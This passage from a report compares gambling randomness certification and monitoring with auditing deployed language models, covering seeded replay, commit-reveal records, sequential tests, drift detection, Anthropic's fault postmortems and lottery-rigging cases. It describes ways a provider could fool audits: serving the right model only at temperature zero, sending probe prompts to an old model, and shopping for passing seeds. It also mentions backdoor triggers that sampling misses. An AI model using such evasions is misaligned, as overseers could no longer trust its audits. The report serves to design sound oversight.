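| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | 83% | 53% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 62% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 77% |

The auditor still could not detect the small change in temperature with 10,000 tokens when the false alarm rate was limited to 1 percent. The honest servers in this comparison used two types of chip, and the difference between the chips hid the change. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

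A shared seed helps because it leaves the provider almost no choice of tokens. Tests on outputs alone had little power to detect 8-bit copies of a model, whereas *DiFR* can detect them within a few thousand tokens. A provider serving a compressed model can also defeat a test based on average probability by adjusting the temperature until its answers match the original model's average. *DiFR* still detected the compressed model after this adjustment.

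The paper also describes a more sensitive method in which the provider sends compressed snapshots of the model's internal activations. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit valid snapshots. Only the check with a shared seed shows that the model's own sampling produced the text.

The shared-seed check requires a way to set the seed for each request and a description of how the software uses it, and few commercial services give customers both. The auditor needs neither at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five public services for Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit weights and Silicon Flow's to those of an 8-bit copy, as each company had advertised. The other three differed more, and at least two of them used an older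 template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

All of these methods need the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on models with private weights. In theory, a provider could prove mathematically that it ran the right model without disclosing the weights. One system from 2024 would take about 41 days to produce such proofs for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

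### A commit-reveal scheme for a model's answer

To adapt the gambling scheme, a provider could first publish hashes of the model's weights and of a secret server seed. The customer sends a prompt and a client seed. The provider hashes the two seeds together with a request number, uses the result as the sampling seed, and returns the answer with a signed record. Later, the provider reveals the server seed, and a verifier with access to the weights recomputes the sampling seed and checks the returned tokens against it.

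Combining a seed from the customer with one from the provider prevents either side from choosing the result. Letting the customer choose the seed alone would be simpler, and chatbot users rarely gain anything by predicting the answer, but with an open model a customer could search for a seed that makes the model break its rules and then submit it.

Xin and colleagues give a formula that lists everything on which an output depends:

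y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, D the software and hardware that run it, T a set of choices fixed for the server, and B whatever else is in the batch. On a server that repeats itself exactly, B has no effect and the verifier needs only the other five. In practice, the record should contain:

| What the verifier needs | What goes wrong without it |
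|---|---|
| The full input, including the system prompt, the conversation template and any results from tools | The verifier computes probabilities for a different text. |
| The weights, identified by a hash | Two models with the same name may have different weights. |
| The sampling method, temperature and other settings | The same random values select different tokens. |
| Both seeds, the request number and the rule for combining them | The provider could have picked a convenient seed. |
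| Software versions, server settings, and the type and number of chips | The verifier cannot tell how much rounding error to expect. |
| The answer as a list of tokens | Several lists of tokens can spell out the same text. |
| A tolerance, set in advance from honest runs | The two sides can argue about what a mismatch means. |

Some services also speed up their models by having a smaller model propose tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The record would then have to show what happened to each proposed token. Karvonen and colleagues outline a check for this case but do not test it.

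*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a hash of the weights in this way, which ties the provider to one model without making the model public. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that such a commitment covers particular weights, not a marketing name, so someone still has to confirm that they belong to the certified model. The procedure in *EigenAI* (2026) needs no tolerance. The auditor runs the same packaged software with the same driver, request and seed, then compares a hash of the new output with the recorded one. A single different token changes the hash completely, so this works only if the server can reproduce its output exactly.

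A verifier can replay only a random sample of answers. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1 percent of its answers, a random sample of 300 would include at least one answer from the cheaper model 95 percent of the time. Replaying that answer would reveal the substitution if the answer was long enough.

The provider must not know in advance which answers the verifier will select. In *VeriLLM* (2025), each computer in a network first commits to its intermediate results, and a hash of all the commitments then determines which results to check. The last computer to commit could still try many false results until the hash selects checks that would miss them. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with training rather than answers, prevents this by using a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. After the provider seals its records, the beacon's next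 number determines which training steps the auditor repeats. A provider could also refuse to cooperate after seeing a selection that would expose it, so a certificate should treat a refusal as a failed check.

Like the casino's version, this scheme can show that an answer came from the stated model and seed, but not how often the model gives harmful answers.

### Choosing seeds that make a system look good

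Replay can make a misleading test result more convincing. Suppose a specification limits failures to 1 percent and requires 299 answers without a failure. A model that fails 2 percent of the time would pass with about one seed in 420, but a developer who privately tried 1,000 seeds would have a 91 percent chance of finding one that passes. The developer could abandon each attempt at the first failure, after about 50 answers on average, so the search would cost about $10,000 at 20 cents an answer. An auditor who replayed the published run would confirm all 299 answers, because the model did produce them.

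Gambling rules forbid the equivalent practice. The federal rule bars operators from arbitrarily discarding or selecting a generator's outputs, and a game that needs a sequence of numbers must use the whole sequence in order. The GLI-19 draft similarly bars games from discarding or delaying an outcome because of its value.

Announcing the seed before the official test is not enough if the developer chose it, since the private search could have come first. The seed has to come from someone else after the developer has submitted the model. An auditor can supply it, but the public then has to trust that the auditor did not try several seeds or share one with the developer. A public beacon removes the need for that trust. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method proposed for the beacon run by NIST, the US standards institute:

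seed = Hash(S ‖ R)

S is a statement published in advance, R is a later value from the beacon, and the bars mean that the two are joined. For an AI audit, the statement would contain the hash of the weights, the settings, the prompt generator, the judge, the sample size and the pass rule. It should also specify which beacon value will be used, so that the developer can't wait for a favourable one. The resulting seed would determine both the prompts and the model's random draws. Similar methods have long been used outside AI. Election auditors use public seeds to choose which ballots to check, and RFC 3797 describes how to select committee members from a published list using random numbers that nobody knows yet.

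A developer could still cheat by publishing 1,000 statements that differ by a single word, getting a different seed for each, and later citing only the one that led to a pass. To prevent this, the regulator can keep a public register that accepts one statement per model version and records a failure if the developer does not report the result by a set date.

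## Monitoring a system after it has been approved

A system can pass every test and still go wrong later because of an update, a new type of device or a mistake in how the operator sets it up. Since September 2016, Britain has therefore required online gambling operators to monitor the games they offer. Under the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards*, an operator must compare each game's actual return to player (RTP) with the advertised figure and look for both overpayments and underpayments. It must also investigate players' complaints about fairness, and can't just reply that the game met the testing standards, because testing can miss errors.

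### How far a payout may stray

In an example from the Gambling Commission, a game designed to pay back 91.68 percent takes £1,200,000 in stakes and pays out £1,085,000, which is 90.42 percent. Whether this shortfall matters depends on the game's volatility and how often people have played it. As in a simulation, the 95 percent margin is 1.96 standard errors. If σ is the standard deviation of a single play, measured in stakes, and n is the number of plays:

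tolerance = 1.96 × σ / √n

The game in the example has a standard deviation of 5.6, so after 50,000 plays the tolerance is 1.96 × 5.6/√50,000 = 0.0491, or 4.91 percentage points. The table also shows the chance that the check would catch a game whose true payout is 2 percentage points too low.

| Plays | Tolerance | 2-point underpayment detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | ±4.91 points | 13 percent |
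| 100,000 | ±3.47 points | 20 percent |
| 400,000 | ±1.74 points | 62 percent |
| 1,000,000 | ±1.10 points | 95 percent |

With 400,000 plays, the example game's shortfall of 1.26 points is within the tolerance. The regulator lets operators raise the confidence level to reduce false alarms, but not above 99 percent, because a very wide tolerance would hide real faults. One failed measurement does not prove that a game is faulty. If an investigation confirms an error, the operator must report it.

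### Rolling windows and separate checks

An operator that measured a game over its whole life would take a long time to notice a fault introduced by a recent update. The Gambling Commission suggests a daily measurement of the previous 30 days, perhaps with a 90-day measurement alongside it. If the example game has 10,000 plays a day, the tolerance is 2.00 points for the 30-day window and 1.16 points for the 90-day window. If an update cuts the RTP by 3 points, the average shortfall reaches the tolerance after about 20 days in the 30-day window and 35 days in the 90-day window. With a cut of 1.5 points, the average shortfall never reaches the 30-day tolerance but reaches the 90-day tolerance after about 70 days.

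Totals can also hide a fault that affects only some players. The regulator has seen errors that existed only in a game's mobile version, after developers adapted it from an older one. Suppose that mobile players account for 100,000 of a million plays and their RTP is 5 percentage points too low. The overall RTP falls by half a point, which the check would catch about 15 percent of the time. A check on the mobile plays alone would catch the fault about 81 percent of the time, even with a tenth of the data.

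Another reason to check stakes separately is that the tolerance formula assumes every play costs the same. If 99 percent of plays cost £1 and 1 percent cost £100, the large bets account for half the money, and 400,000 plays give only as much information about the RTP as 15,700 equal ones. The correct tolerance is then 8.8 points, and an operator that used 1.74 points would fail a sound game about 70 percent of the time.

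A game's overall RTP can be correct even when one feature is faulty. Some games let players gamble their winnings on a double-or-nothing bet, for example, and an unfair bet may not be detectable from the overall RTP. For virtual horse races, where the return depends on players' choices, the operator can instead count how often each horse wins.

### Whether to test randomness during play

Gaming Laboratories International is more sceptical of continuous testing. Its 2026 draft of GLI-19 covers hardware generators, which take their randomness from small physical events such as electrical noise. The operator must monitor whether the generator is working and disable the game if a malfunction means that randomness is no longer guaranteed, unless a backup takes over. But in a note, the organisation advises against "run time statistical tests" unless the supplier specifies them. It concludes that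 any threshold used during continuous play would either miss true failures or produce too many false alarms.

This is good advice when an alarm automatically stops the game. If 1,000 machines each ran a test every minute with a false alarm rate of one in a million, together they would shut down without cause about 526 times a year. A simple check that the device is responding would catch many breakdowns without causing these shutdowns.

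The British approach makes more sense when an alarm leads a person to investigate, since a false alarm then takes up only some staff time. RTP monitoring also covers the prizes, settings and updates, any of which can be wrong while the generator works perfectly. Likewise, an unannounced update can change a language model's behaviour, and checking that the server responds would not show that the model had started refusing fewer dangerous requests.

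### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

The draft's concern about thresholds still applies. At 95 percent confidence, a sound game measured daily will be outside its tolerance on about 18 days a year, and an operator with 1,000 sound games will have about 50 outside tolerance on any given day. A second failure the next day adds little evidence, because successive 30-day windows share 29 days of play. Failures in two separate months are much stronger evidence of a fault, because a sound game would fail in both only about once in 400 pairs of months.

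Repeated checks also inflate the false alarm rate when each one tests all the data collected so far. With ten equally spaced checks, each at a nominal 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the checks continue.

Similar errors occur in AI monitoring. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common method of monitoring a model judge, which compares its scores with human scores over a rolling window and repeats the test at every new observation. With each test run at the 5 percent significance level, the method raised an alarm on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed. In another 60 streams that did contain a change, 16 alarms came before it.

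### A test that stays valid at every look

A *sequential test* lets the auditor look at the results as often as they like without raising the false alarm rate above its stated limit. One way to build such a test is to treat evidence as winnings from a bet.

Suppose a certificate states that a shop assistant fails in at most 10 percent of conversations, and the auditor worries that the rate has risen to 30 percent. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. After a failure, the auditor multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and after a success by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. These multipliers are the *betting scores*. If the true failure rate is exactly 10 percent, the average score is:

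0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7 / 0.9) = 1

The bet is then fair, and if the true rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. A short run might look like this:

| Conversation | Result | Betting score | Money after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.78 | $0.78 |
| 2 | Success | 0.78 | $0.60 |
| 3 | Failure | 3 | $1.81 |
| 4 | Success | 0.78 | $1.41 |
| 5 | Failure | 3 | $4.23 |
| 6 | Success | 0.78 | $3.29 |
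| 7 | Failure | 3 | $9.88 |
| 8 | Success | 0.78 | $7.68 |
| 9 | Failure | 3 | $23.05 |

The auditor raises the alarm when the money reaches $20. By *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, a system that meets the certificate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. This is because no rule for when to stop can make a fair bet profitable. If an auditor who stopped at $20 got there more than 5 percent of the time, the auditor would end with an average of more than $20 × 0.05 = $1, the amount they started with.

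*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the general rule that monitoring can use any nonnegative score whose average under the null hypothesis, given everything observed so far, is at most 1. The alarm threshold is 1/alpha. The conversations need not be independent, as long as each one's chance of failure, given the earlier ones, is at most 10 percent.

A long period of good behaviour can make this test slow. After 100 conversations with ten failures, the auditor's dollar has shrunk to about a thousandth of a cent. If the failure rate then rose to 30 percent, the test would need roughly 95 more conversations to raise an alarm, compared with about 20 for a fresh bet. The auditor could start a new bet each month and raise the threshold to $240, which keeps the total false alarm rate for the year at or below 5 percent. At that threshold, a fresh bet would need about 36 conversations to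 detect the change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a real change as the central one in monitoring.

### Detecting a shift in behaviour

The shop example needs a fixed limit on the failure rate. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, instead compare a current model with an earlier one. They give both models the same prompts and score each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier results which scores are more typical of which model, and uses this to set the next bet:

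betting score = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

Here b is the original model's behaviour score, b′ is the current model's, and φ is the network's output, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each bet is set before its result is known, so the bet remains fair if nothing has changed. The tolerance ε is the size of change that the auditor will accept, measured as the largest average difference that a network of this kind could find. Dividing by exp(ε) makes the test less sensitive. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it reduces the evidence by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the evidence of a change has to grow by more than that factor.

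Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, saving ten altered versions of each. With 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent when they compared the original models with themselves.

They also trained Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five resulting models became more toxic, and the test detected all five when it used a low tolerance and 4,000 prompts. The most toxic model, whose training tasks included describing computer code and spotting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A developer who monitors only the skills that an update was meant to improve could therefore miss a harmful change.

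The test needs a way to score the behaviour, and one may not exist for behaviours like deception. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which change the model's behaviour only on special inputs that are unlikely to appear in ordinary prompts.

Another danger is that the judge changes while the system stays the same. To detect this, Li uses a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores some of them at regular intervals, and a separate betting test checks whether its disagreement with the human labels has changed. The system can't affect these old answers, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. In Li's experiments, this test detected the replacement of one Gemini judge by another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system. A stricter prompt for the judge was harder to diagnose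 because it also lowered the system's scores. Li's method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

Li found the same problem with totals that the gambling regulator found. When a mild fault affected only one topic, a test on the pooled scores never detected it, but separate tests for each topic could.

### Tracking a model through one token

Behavioural tests are too expensive to run every hour on hundreds of services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect that a model has changed. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. An update usually changes most of a model's weights, so it shifts these values even for a meaningless prompt.

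The log-probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, so Chauvin and colleagues compare averages. They take the absolute difference between each token's average log-probability in two samples, then average these differences over all tokens. They use a permutation test to check whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open models, alongside a set of algebra questions and the kernel test by Gao and colleagues. The table shows how often an altered model looked more different from the original than an unaltered copy did. Guessing would score 50 percent. The costs are for hourly tests of GPT-4.1.

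| Method | Altered model looked more different | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 91.5 percent | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8 percent | $332 |
| Kernel test | 67.0 percent | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but no provider confirmed a change. They report contacting four providers, of which xAI and Fireworks did not reply and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details.

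The method can't show whether a change came from an updated model or a new chip, or whether users would notice it, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to run behavioural tests. A dishonest provider could also recognise the "x" requests and send them to the old model.

Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does not need them. It searches for prompts on which the model's top tokens are nearly tied, so that a tiny change to the model can change which token it returns. This costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the output, which makes it a better option for models whose log-probabilities are no longer available.

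### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. The company described them in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

| Fault | Effect on outputs | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Lower-quality answers | 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, rising to 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August |
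| Misconfigured servers gave unlikely tokens high probabilities | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of top-ranked tokens | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

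In the refund example, losing the top token would prevent the assistant from ever saying "Yes" and raise the probability of "No" from 0.3 to 0.6. Engineers had hidden this fault with a workaround in December 2024, then removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. The fault depended partly on batch size, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

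Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admitted that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers increased the number of misdirected requests. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

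Some simple arithmetic shows why an overall score would have struggled to reveal the routing fault in its early weeks. Suppose that Claude normally succeeds on 90 percent of requests, but on only 80 percent of the misdirected ones. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall rate falls by 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points, to 89.92 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at a 5 percent false alarm rate, the number of requests needed in each period is about:

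n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0906) / 0.0008² ≈ 2.2 million

At 20 cents to generate and judge each answer, the two periods would cost almost $900,000. If 16 percent of requests were affected, about 5,900 requests per period would be enough. Testing the affected servers separately would take only about 200 requests per period. The company would not know in advance which servers were affected, but even checking 100 groups of servers, with a Bonferroni correction, would take about 470 requests per group, or 47,000 per period.

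Log-probability tracking would also have had trouble detecting this fault. With 0.8 percent of requests going to the wrong servers, a tracker that sent one request an hour would have had an 82 percent chance of reaching none of those servers in a day. Some users were affected more than others because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misdirected message.

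Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and switched to an exact method of ranking tokens. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the company for turning to more evaluations when it seemed to lack basic unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the right result. His criticism is strong in the case of the ranking fault, which a short program could reproduce, but a unit test of the ranking code would not have caught the misdirected requests.

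### Another three faults in 2026

Claude Code had similar trouble the following spring. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes were responsible:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour began clearing it at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
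- On 16 April, a new instruction told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. The company withdrew it on 20 April because it had reduced the quality of Claude's code.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had tested the new instruction for weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 percent drop on one test. If that meant the success rate fell from 70 to 67 percent, a comparison on 500 independent tasks per version would detect the drop only about 17 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require about 3,800 tasks per version.

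Users again noticed the problem before the company's evaluations detected it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. The British rule on investigating complaints would be useful here, especially if the provider also had to tell complainants how their results compared with the expected performance.

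Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce the model's ability will also go through a longer trial and a gradual release. None of the three faults affected the API, so an auditor who monitored only the API would have seen nothing wrong. A certificate for a product like Claude Code therefore has to cover its default settings, its instructions and the way it handles earlier reasoning, and auditors have to monitor the product itself.

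## How tampering with lotteries and gambling machines was discovered

The fullest record of a rigged random number generator comes from the case of Eddie Tipton, who was information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association. The association, based in Iowa, runs games shared by American state lotteries. It also built computers that drew the winning numbers, and Tipton wrote their software. According to Fortune's *Lottery probe expands* (2015), 37 states and territories used the association's generators.

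### The ticket nobody claimed

In December 2010, a ticket bought in Des Moines won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot. FindLaw's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, the text of a 2017 Iowa Supreme Court ruling, describes the safeguards. Officials flipped a coin before each draw to decide which of two computers would pick the numbers. Neither computer was connected to the internet, and a camera recorded the room. But when Tipton went in to change the computers' clocks that November, the camera was faulty and recorded only about one second of every minute. His colleagues in the room noticed nothing unusual and testified that they relied on his expertise.

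Nobody tried to claim the prize for almost a year. Then a man in Quebec phoned with the correct serial number, but his account of buying the ticket didn't match the shop's security video. He later admitted that he represented an anonymous owner. Lawyers for a Belizean trust presented the ticket just over an hour before the deadline, but the lottery refused to pay because Iowa requires winners to be named. In October 2014, investigators released the video, and within a week an employee of Maine's lottery had identified the buyer as Tipton, whose job made him ineligible to play.

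A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, although nobody had found the altered code. Iowa had wiped both computers when it retired them. Prosecutors suggested he had used a thumb drive to install a program that later deleted itself, but Tipton eventually gave a simpler explanation.

After the trial, a caller from Texas told the prosecutor that Tipton's brother had won a lottery about ten years earlier. According to Artful Living, a magazine that republished a New York Times article on the case, investigators then loaded about 45,000 winning tickets into spreadsheets and searched for people connected with Tipton. They found six suspicious tickets. One belonged to Tipton's best friend, Robert Rhodes, who had won Wisconsin's Megabucks game on 29 December 2007, three years to the day before the Iowa draw.

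### The altered file in Wisconsin

Wisconsin retired its three machines in 2013 but, unlike Iowa, kept them intact in locked storage. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes what examiners found on them.

The association would have submitted the machines' code for outside verification before the lottery used them, and the lottery held regular security audits. Tipton attended some of the audits, sometimes had remote access for maintenance, and helped update the software in late 2007, shortly before Rhodes won.

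The examiners concentrated on a library file, which contains code that the main program calls on when it runs. The file on the machines, QVRNG.DLL, was not the one that the association had submitted for verification. It replaced the normal random draw with a predictable one when three conditions held:

1. It was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year.
2. The draw took place after 8 p.m.
3. It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

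The code then computed two seeds from facts that an insider could know, such as the machine's name, the range of numbers in the game and how many numbers it had to draw. The examiners checked the records of past Megabucks draws and identified four that met all the conditions:

| Draw | Day of the week | Day of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2007 | Saturday | 363 |
| 22 November 2008 | Saturday | 327 |
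| 27 May 2009 | Wednesday | 147 |
| 29 December 2010 | Wednesday | 363 |

The dates fall a day earlier in leap years. Day 327 is normally 23 November, but in 2008 it was 22 November, so anyone who searched the records only for 23 November would have missed that draw. The machines stayed in use until 2013, and draws on 23 November 2011 and 26 May 2012, which the complaint does not mention, would also have met the conditions for the day and the weekday.

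Because of their spacing, at most one of the three dates can fall on a Wednesday or Saturday in the same year. The altered code could therefore affect at most one of Wisconsin's roughly 104 Megabucks draws each year.

### Replaying the draws

The examiners recreated the conditions of the four draws on the original machines, and each time the machines produced exactly the numbers that had been drawn. For 29 December 2007, these were 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49, the numbers on Rhodes's ticket.

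This is extremely strong evidence. A Megabucks draw picks six numbers from 49, so there are 13,983,816 possible combinations. The chance of matching one past draw by luck is about 1 in 14 million, and the chance of matching all four is about 1 in 4 × 10^28.

A replay should not have worked on an untampered machine of this type. According to Artful Living, the association's generators normally took their seed from a Geiger counter that measured radiation in the surrounding air, and nobody could recreate that reading years later. The successful replay in Wisconsin therefore showed that the machine had not used its source of randomness. In a system designed for replay, by contrast, a successful replay supports the operator's claim that the draw was honest.

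None of this would have been possible if Wisconsin had wiped its machines as Iowa did. For this reason, an AI regulator could require providers to keep the weights and serving software of retired model versions for several years.

### What Rhodes said about the file

Rhodes gave investigators a statement under an agreement with prosecutors. He said that Tipton had handed him index cards with several series of numbers before the 2007 draw and told him to play them all. Before the 2010 draw, he received one or two more cards but had second thoughts and played only some of the series, leaving out the one that won.

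Rhodes also said that Tipton claimed to have got the file past the auditors by compiling the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and putting in his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents. If it is just the sum of all the bytes, a programmer can change some bytes and adjust others to keep the total the same. A byte-by-byte comparison or a cryptographic hash would still reveal the change.

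This part of the story comes from Rhodes's memory of what Tipton told him, and other accounts don't quite match it. Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) describes two additional chunks of code in the file, and Artful Living reports that the addition was too small to change the file's size radically. Neither mentions an identical size.

It is also unclear when Tipton made the switch. Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, notes that the alteration apparently came after a security audit. Tipton told investigators that he inserted the code only once, and Artful Living adds that machines containing it went out across the country after Gaming Laboratories International had approved the code. The complaint supports the view that outside reviewers checked one file and the machines ran another. In that case, the requirement in the 2026 draft of GLI-19 that a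 laboratory be able to compile the code itself would help only if someone also compared the result with the files on the installed machines.

Fox Business' *Memo* reports that an independent audit found that the association lacked security protocols and oversight. In August 2015, the Iowa Lottery's head of security recommended suspending four games until the lottery could assure customers that the games were secure, but the lottery kept selling them.

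### Why certification could not have caught it

If the laboratory tested the file that the association submitted, its statistical tests examined a generator without the extra code. Even if it had tested a machine with the altered file, the machine would have behaved like an unaltered one on any ordinary day, and the laboratory could have drawn a billion sets of numbers without finding a fault. Tests run only during office hours would never have met the second condition, whatever the date.

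Setting the machine's clock to random dates and times would hardly have helped detect the tampering. All three conditions are met about 1/2,555 of the time, so 10,000 draws at random moments would include about four altered ones, each of which would look like any other set of six numbers.

The record of past draws was just as uninformative. From the first affected draw to the last, Wisconsin held 314 Megabucks draws, four of which were altered. In 314 fair draws, each number from 1 to 49 should come up about 38 times, with a standard deviation of about 6. Even if all four altered draws had contained the same number, its expected count would have risen by only 3.5, well within normal variation.

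The fault was obvious under the right conditions. Tipton prepared for a draw by setting a test computer to its date and time and running the program repeatedly. According to Artful Living, the 2010 Iowa draw had a few hundred possible results instead of nearly 11 million. If there were 300, a laboratory that set the clock the same way and drew 50 times would have had about a 99 percent chance of seeing a repeated result. With a sound Megabucks generator, the chance would be about 1 in 11,000.

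Testing on the right date therefore mattered far more than collecting a large sample. The laboratory could not have guessed that date without reading the code on the machine. AI models can have triggers that are just as hard to find by sampling.

A statistical approach worked much better when applied to the winners. A single Hot Lotto ticket had about a 1 in 11 million chance of winning the jackpot, and the man who bought the winning ticket was responsible for the generator's security. But checking winners could reveal an altered draw only if someone connected with Tipton claimed a prize from it. The complaint links only one of Wisconsin's four altered draws to a winning ticket.

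### Weighted balls in Pennsylvania

In 1980, a group rigged Pennsylvania's daily lottery by weighting the balls. The lottery used three machines, each of which blew one numbered ball to the top to give a digit. Before the draw on 24 April, the group injected white latex paint into substitute balls for every digit except 4 and 6, then swapped them for the real ones. The heavier balls stayed down, which left only the eight three-digit numbers made up of 4s and 6s as possible results. The group bought tickets for all eight, and the number drawn was 666.

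The main check was supervision by a lottery official, with a retired member of the public as a witness. The official was among those later convicted, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Most state lotteries are clean, but some corruption is seeping in* reports that the machines stood unattended for up to 15 minutes at a time. The grand jury found that the television announcer, Nick Perry, had set up the balls in two of the machines, a job that belonged solely to the lottery's district manager. Perry was convicted in 1981 but always denied taking part.

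The payout attracted attention first. The lottery paid winners $3,502,425, or 338 percent of the $1,036,580 bet that day, according to Butler Eagle's *Lottery scandal brought down beloved TV personality*. *Memorandum and Order* (Rogers, 1980), a court document from that August, also mentions the extraordinary payout and the suggestions of a fix that followed. The draw itself gave no statistical evidence of fraud, because 666 is as likely as any other number.

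The payout alone was weak evidence of tampering. Many people bet on triple digits, and the lottery had paid out 312 percent of stakes when 888 came up in 1979. A convicted bookmaker claimed that the 888 draw had been rigged too, but the grand jury's charges covered only the 666 draw. Even without the conspirators' winnings, which The Christian Science Monitor puts at $1.18 million, the 1980 payout would have been more than twice the stakes.

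The pattern of bets was more revealing. PSP-HEMC, the Pennsylvania State Police museum, notes that ticket sales were unusually heavy for all the combinations of 4s and 6s. Ordinary players might favour 444 and 666, but they have little reason to favour 464 or 646.

The group had also bet with illegal bookmakers, who used the state's number for their own games. Most of them suspected a fix and refused to pay, which triggered the official investigation, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A bar owner then told investigators about customers who had bought hundreds of these tickets and made a strange phone call. The call had gone to the announcer's booth at the television station. Investigators also reviewed tapes of the draw and saw that only the 4s and 6s were light enough to rise, which they could not have learned from the three winning digits alone.

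Pennsylvania later added test draws, with 12 before each evening draw and three after it, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lottery Nothing fishy about 7 7 7 7* (2010). These would easily detect balls like those used in 1980. A fair three-digit draw contains only 4s and 6s eight times in 1,000, so two such results in a row would occur by chance about once in 16,000 pairs of draws. The test works only if the balls stay the same throughout, so someone could swap them just before the real draw and again just after it without being detected by any of the 15 test draws.

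### The inspector who rigged slot machines

Ronald Harris worked for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, whose agents used laptops in casinos to check that slot machines were running properly. Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* describes how he wrote a program for those laptops that secretly altered the machines during the check. An altered machine would then pay a jackpot when a player bet a particular sequence of coins.

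The machine was therefore tampered with through the inspection itself, and testing its outputs probably would not have revealed this. If the secret sequence were ten bets of one to three coins each, for example, there would be 59,049 possible sequences. A test that always bet one coin would trigger the jackpot only if the secret sequence was ten single coins.

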